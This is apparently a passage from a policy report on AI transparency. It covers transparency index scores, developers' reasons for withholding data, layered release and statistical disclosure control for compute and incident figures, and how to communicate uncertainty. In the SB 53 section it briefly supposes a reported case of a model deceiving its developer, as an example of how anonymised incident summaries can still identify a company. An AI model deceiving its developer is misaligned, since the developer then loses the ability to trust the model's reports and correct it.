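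The Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 41 attracted a lot of attention, but it is weaker evidence than AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* suggested when it called the fall "the sharpest single-year signal on AI opacity" since the index began. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the criteria changed. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same.

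The group of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new and averaged 21.5 points, while some high scorers from 2024 had dropped out. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, compared with 17 points for the full group.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

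The Transparency Index scores whether companies disclose information, not whether the information is true. A company that published an invented figure for training compute could get the same point as one that published the real figure. A company could also get the point without publishing a figure, if it said that it lacked the information and named the supplier who had it.

A low score can also mean that the researchers missed a disclosure. Six companies, including Anthropic, didn't submit reports, so the researchers searched for their disclosures themselves and had an AI agent repeat the search. For an average of 13 items per company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove.

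The scores are also out of date, since they describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced. Someone who wants to know about a current model can read the developer's own report and use the list of 100 items to see what is missing.

### Reasons for withholding data

Developers give four main reasons for keeping data from the public, and each is better for some figures than for others.

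**Trade secrets.** A detailed recipe for training data could save a competitor months of work. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the summaries would reveal trade secrets. The argument is much weaker for total training compute, which competitors can already roughly estimate.

**Security.** Publishing how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. The public could instead learn whether an outside expert had tested the protection.

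**Personal data.** Incident reports may identify victims, and employees' reports may identify the employee. Officials can usually remove names and still publish what happened.

**Speeding up rivals.** Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment, and it is the hardest to judge from outside.

Some companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index gave poorer reasons. One told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, but that describes the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

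Regulators can make mistakes, and outsiders can find them only if the data is published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that transparency can help competition and public trust. Publication also puts pressure on regulators, because alarming reports are harder to ignore once voters have read them.

### Releasing data in layers

Most of these conflicts go away if different readers get different amounts of detail.

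| Figure | Regulator | Approved researchers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Exact value, logs and invoices | Value to two digits, with the method | Range, date and whether anyone checked it |
| Compute allocation | Monthly records | Quarterly shares for each company | A wide range now, exact shares later |
| Incidents | Full report and logs | Detailed account without personal data | What happened, how serious it was and what changed |
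| Protection of model weights | Full description | Usually nothing | Whether an outsider tested it |

Statistical offices have long given researchers controlled access to confidential data. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, an American survey from around 2005, the Census Bureau let approved researchers use confidential business records in secure centres. The researchers swore to keep the data secret and did all their analysis on site, and the bureau applied its confidentiality rules to the results before publication. The bureau considered researchers' use of the records the best way to check the quality of its data.

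An AI regulator could copy this fairly easily, though researchers without ties to developers would be as hard to find as auditors without such ties. The regulator could at least require researchers to wait a set period before taking a job with a developer.

### California's yearly summaries

California's SB 53 includes a simple form of layered release. From 1 January 2027, the disaster agency CalOES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees whose jobs cover such risks.

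The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't expressly require either office to publish its report. The public will probably see the report on incidents, because the State of California's register of agency reports has a column for a link to it. But the original incident reports remain exempt from public records requests.

Neither summary has to cover the developers' assessments of risk from internal use, so the public may learn least about the models it can't test. The summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

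Leaving out company names won't protect anonymity well if there are only one or two incidents. If CalOES reports a single case in which a model deceived its developer, and a newspaper has already covered such a case, readers will probably be able to identify the company. If CalOES removes enough detail to prevent this, the public may learn little more than that one incident occurred. For incidents that are already public, it would make more sense to name the company and explain what happened.

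### How a total can reveal one company's figure

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways published statistics can reveal confidential information: identity disclosure, which is linking a record to a particular person or company, and attribute disclosure, which is learning something about them, such as their income. With only a few frontier developers, everyone already knows who is in the data, so attribute disclosure is the main danger.

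Suppose three companies report 60, 35 and 5 units of computing power, and a regulator publishes only the total of 100. The second company subtracts its own 35 and learns that the other two have 65 between them. The largest company therefore has at most 65 units, which is within 8.3% of the true figure:

(65 − 60) / 60 = 0.083

The error is exactly the third company's 5 units, so the smaller the remaining companies are, the better the guess. Statistical offices use this fact in the p% rule. They withhold a total if

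total − largest − second largest < p% of the largest

In the example, the left side is 5. If p is 10, the right side is 6, so the office withholds the total. If p is 5, the right side is 3 and the office publishes it.

The Census Bureau keeps its value of p secret because a company that knew it could estimate a competitor's figure more closely. If the second company knew that p was 5, it could infer from the publication of the total that the third company had at least 5% as much as the largest. The largest could then have at most 65 / 1.05 = 61.9 units, which is much closer to 60.

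Simpler rules that only count contributors are less reliable. *Managing the risk of disclosure*, an Australian government guide, lists 3, 5 and 10 as common minimums for the number of contributors to a published figure. A minimum of three would allow the total in the example, and a minimum of ten would block almost every statistic about frontier developers. The p% rule depends on the companies' sizes, so a total from five companies with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units would pass easily, because the smallest three add up to 45, or 150% of the largest.

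Two published totals can together reveal one company's figure even if neither does so alone. If the total rises from 100 to 112 units in the quarter when a fourth company starts reporting, and the other companies' figures have barely changed, readers can infer that the newcomer has about 12 units. The same thing can happen if California and New York publish totals for groups that differ by one company, so their regulators need to compare tables before either publishes.

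### Delay, ranges and consent

Delaying publication works well for figures that go out of date quickly. If a company's computing power doubles every nine months, it has about four times as much after 18 months, so rivals can learn little from the old figure about what the company can do now. But the figure is also published too late to serve as a warning, so delayed data is better for studying trends than for holding a company to a current promise.

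A regulator can publish ranges immediately. If the regulator in the example says only that the total is between 80 and 120, the second company can conclude only that the largest has at most 85 units, which is 42% above the true figure. The public loses some precision but would still see the rise in a quarterly series, because at the same rate of growth a total of 100 would pass 120 in about two and a half months.

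Statistical offices sometimes randomly round small counts up or down to the nearest multiple of three. This is a bad idea for serious incidents, because a year with one death could appear as a year with none.

A regulator can also ask companies for permission to publish figures that could reveal their data. The US agriculture department's statistics agency did this for some of its estimates, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. Everyone whose data could be revealed had to agree and to renew the agreement every five years, and they could withdraw. One company's consent can expose another's data. Suppose three companies have 60, 35 and 5 units. If the first two let the regulator publish their figures next to the total, readers can work out the third company's figure, whether it agreed or not.

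Legislators should consider naming the companies behind the most important figures instead of keeping them anonymous. Statistical offices promise secrecy partly because they need thousands of businesses to answer honestly. A regulator that watches five companies and can fine them depends less on their goodwill.

### Showing uncertainty to lay readers

Officials who worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust a figure can probably publish a numerical range without losing much trust. In 2020 van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a range noticed that the figure was uncertain, but they trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague wording, such as saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more. The experiments covered topics such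 as unemployment and migration rather than AI, but there is no obvious reason why AI figures would be different.

A public figure should therefore come with a numerical range, a date, a source and a statement of whether anyone checked it. For the imaginary model in the sample record, a regulator could write:

> Training Example-3 took about 8 trillion trillion operations, and the true number is probably between 5.6 and 10.4 trillion trillion. Stricter EU rules start at 10 trillion trillion. The training figure is as of 30 September 2026 and comes from the developer. Nobody outside the company has checked it.

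This is short enough for a newspaper to print in full. It also gives the legal threshold, which most readers would need to judge whether 8 trillion trillion is a lot.

Readers can misunderstand a figure even when it is published with a careful range. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a "time horizon" of about 14.5 hours on software tasks, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model may finish in much less time, or fail. Many people thought such figures showed how long a model could work alone, and that month *MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart of them the most misunderstood graph in AI.

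METR had published both the definition and the range, but the name "time horizon" suggested the wrong meaning, and people repeated the number without the explanation. A better label would have been "length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time", which is clumsy but hard to misquote. Regulators could test their own labels cheaply by showing a draft to a few dozen people outside the field and asking them to explain the figure in their own words.
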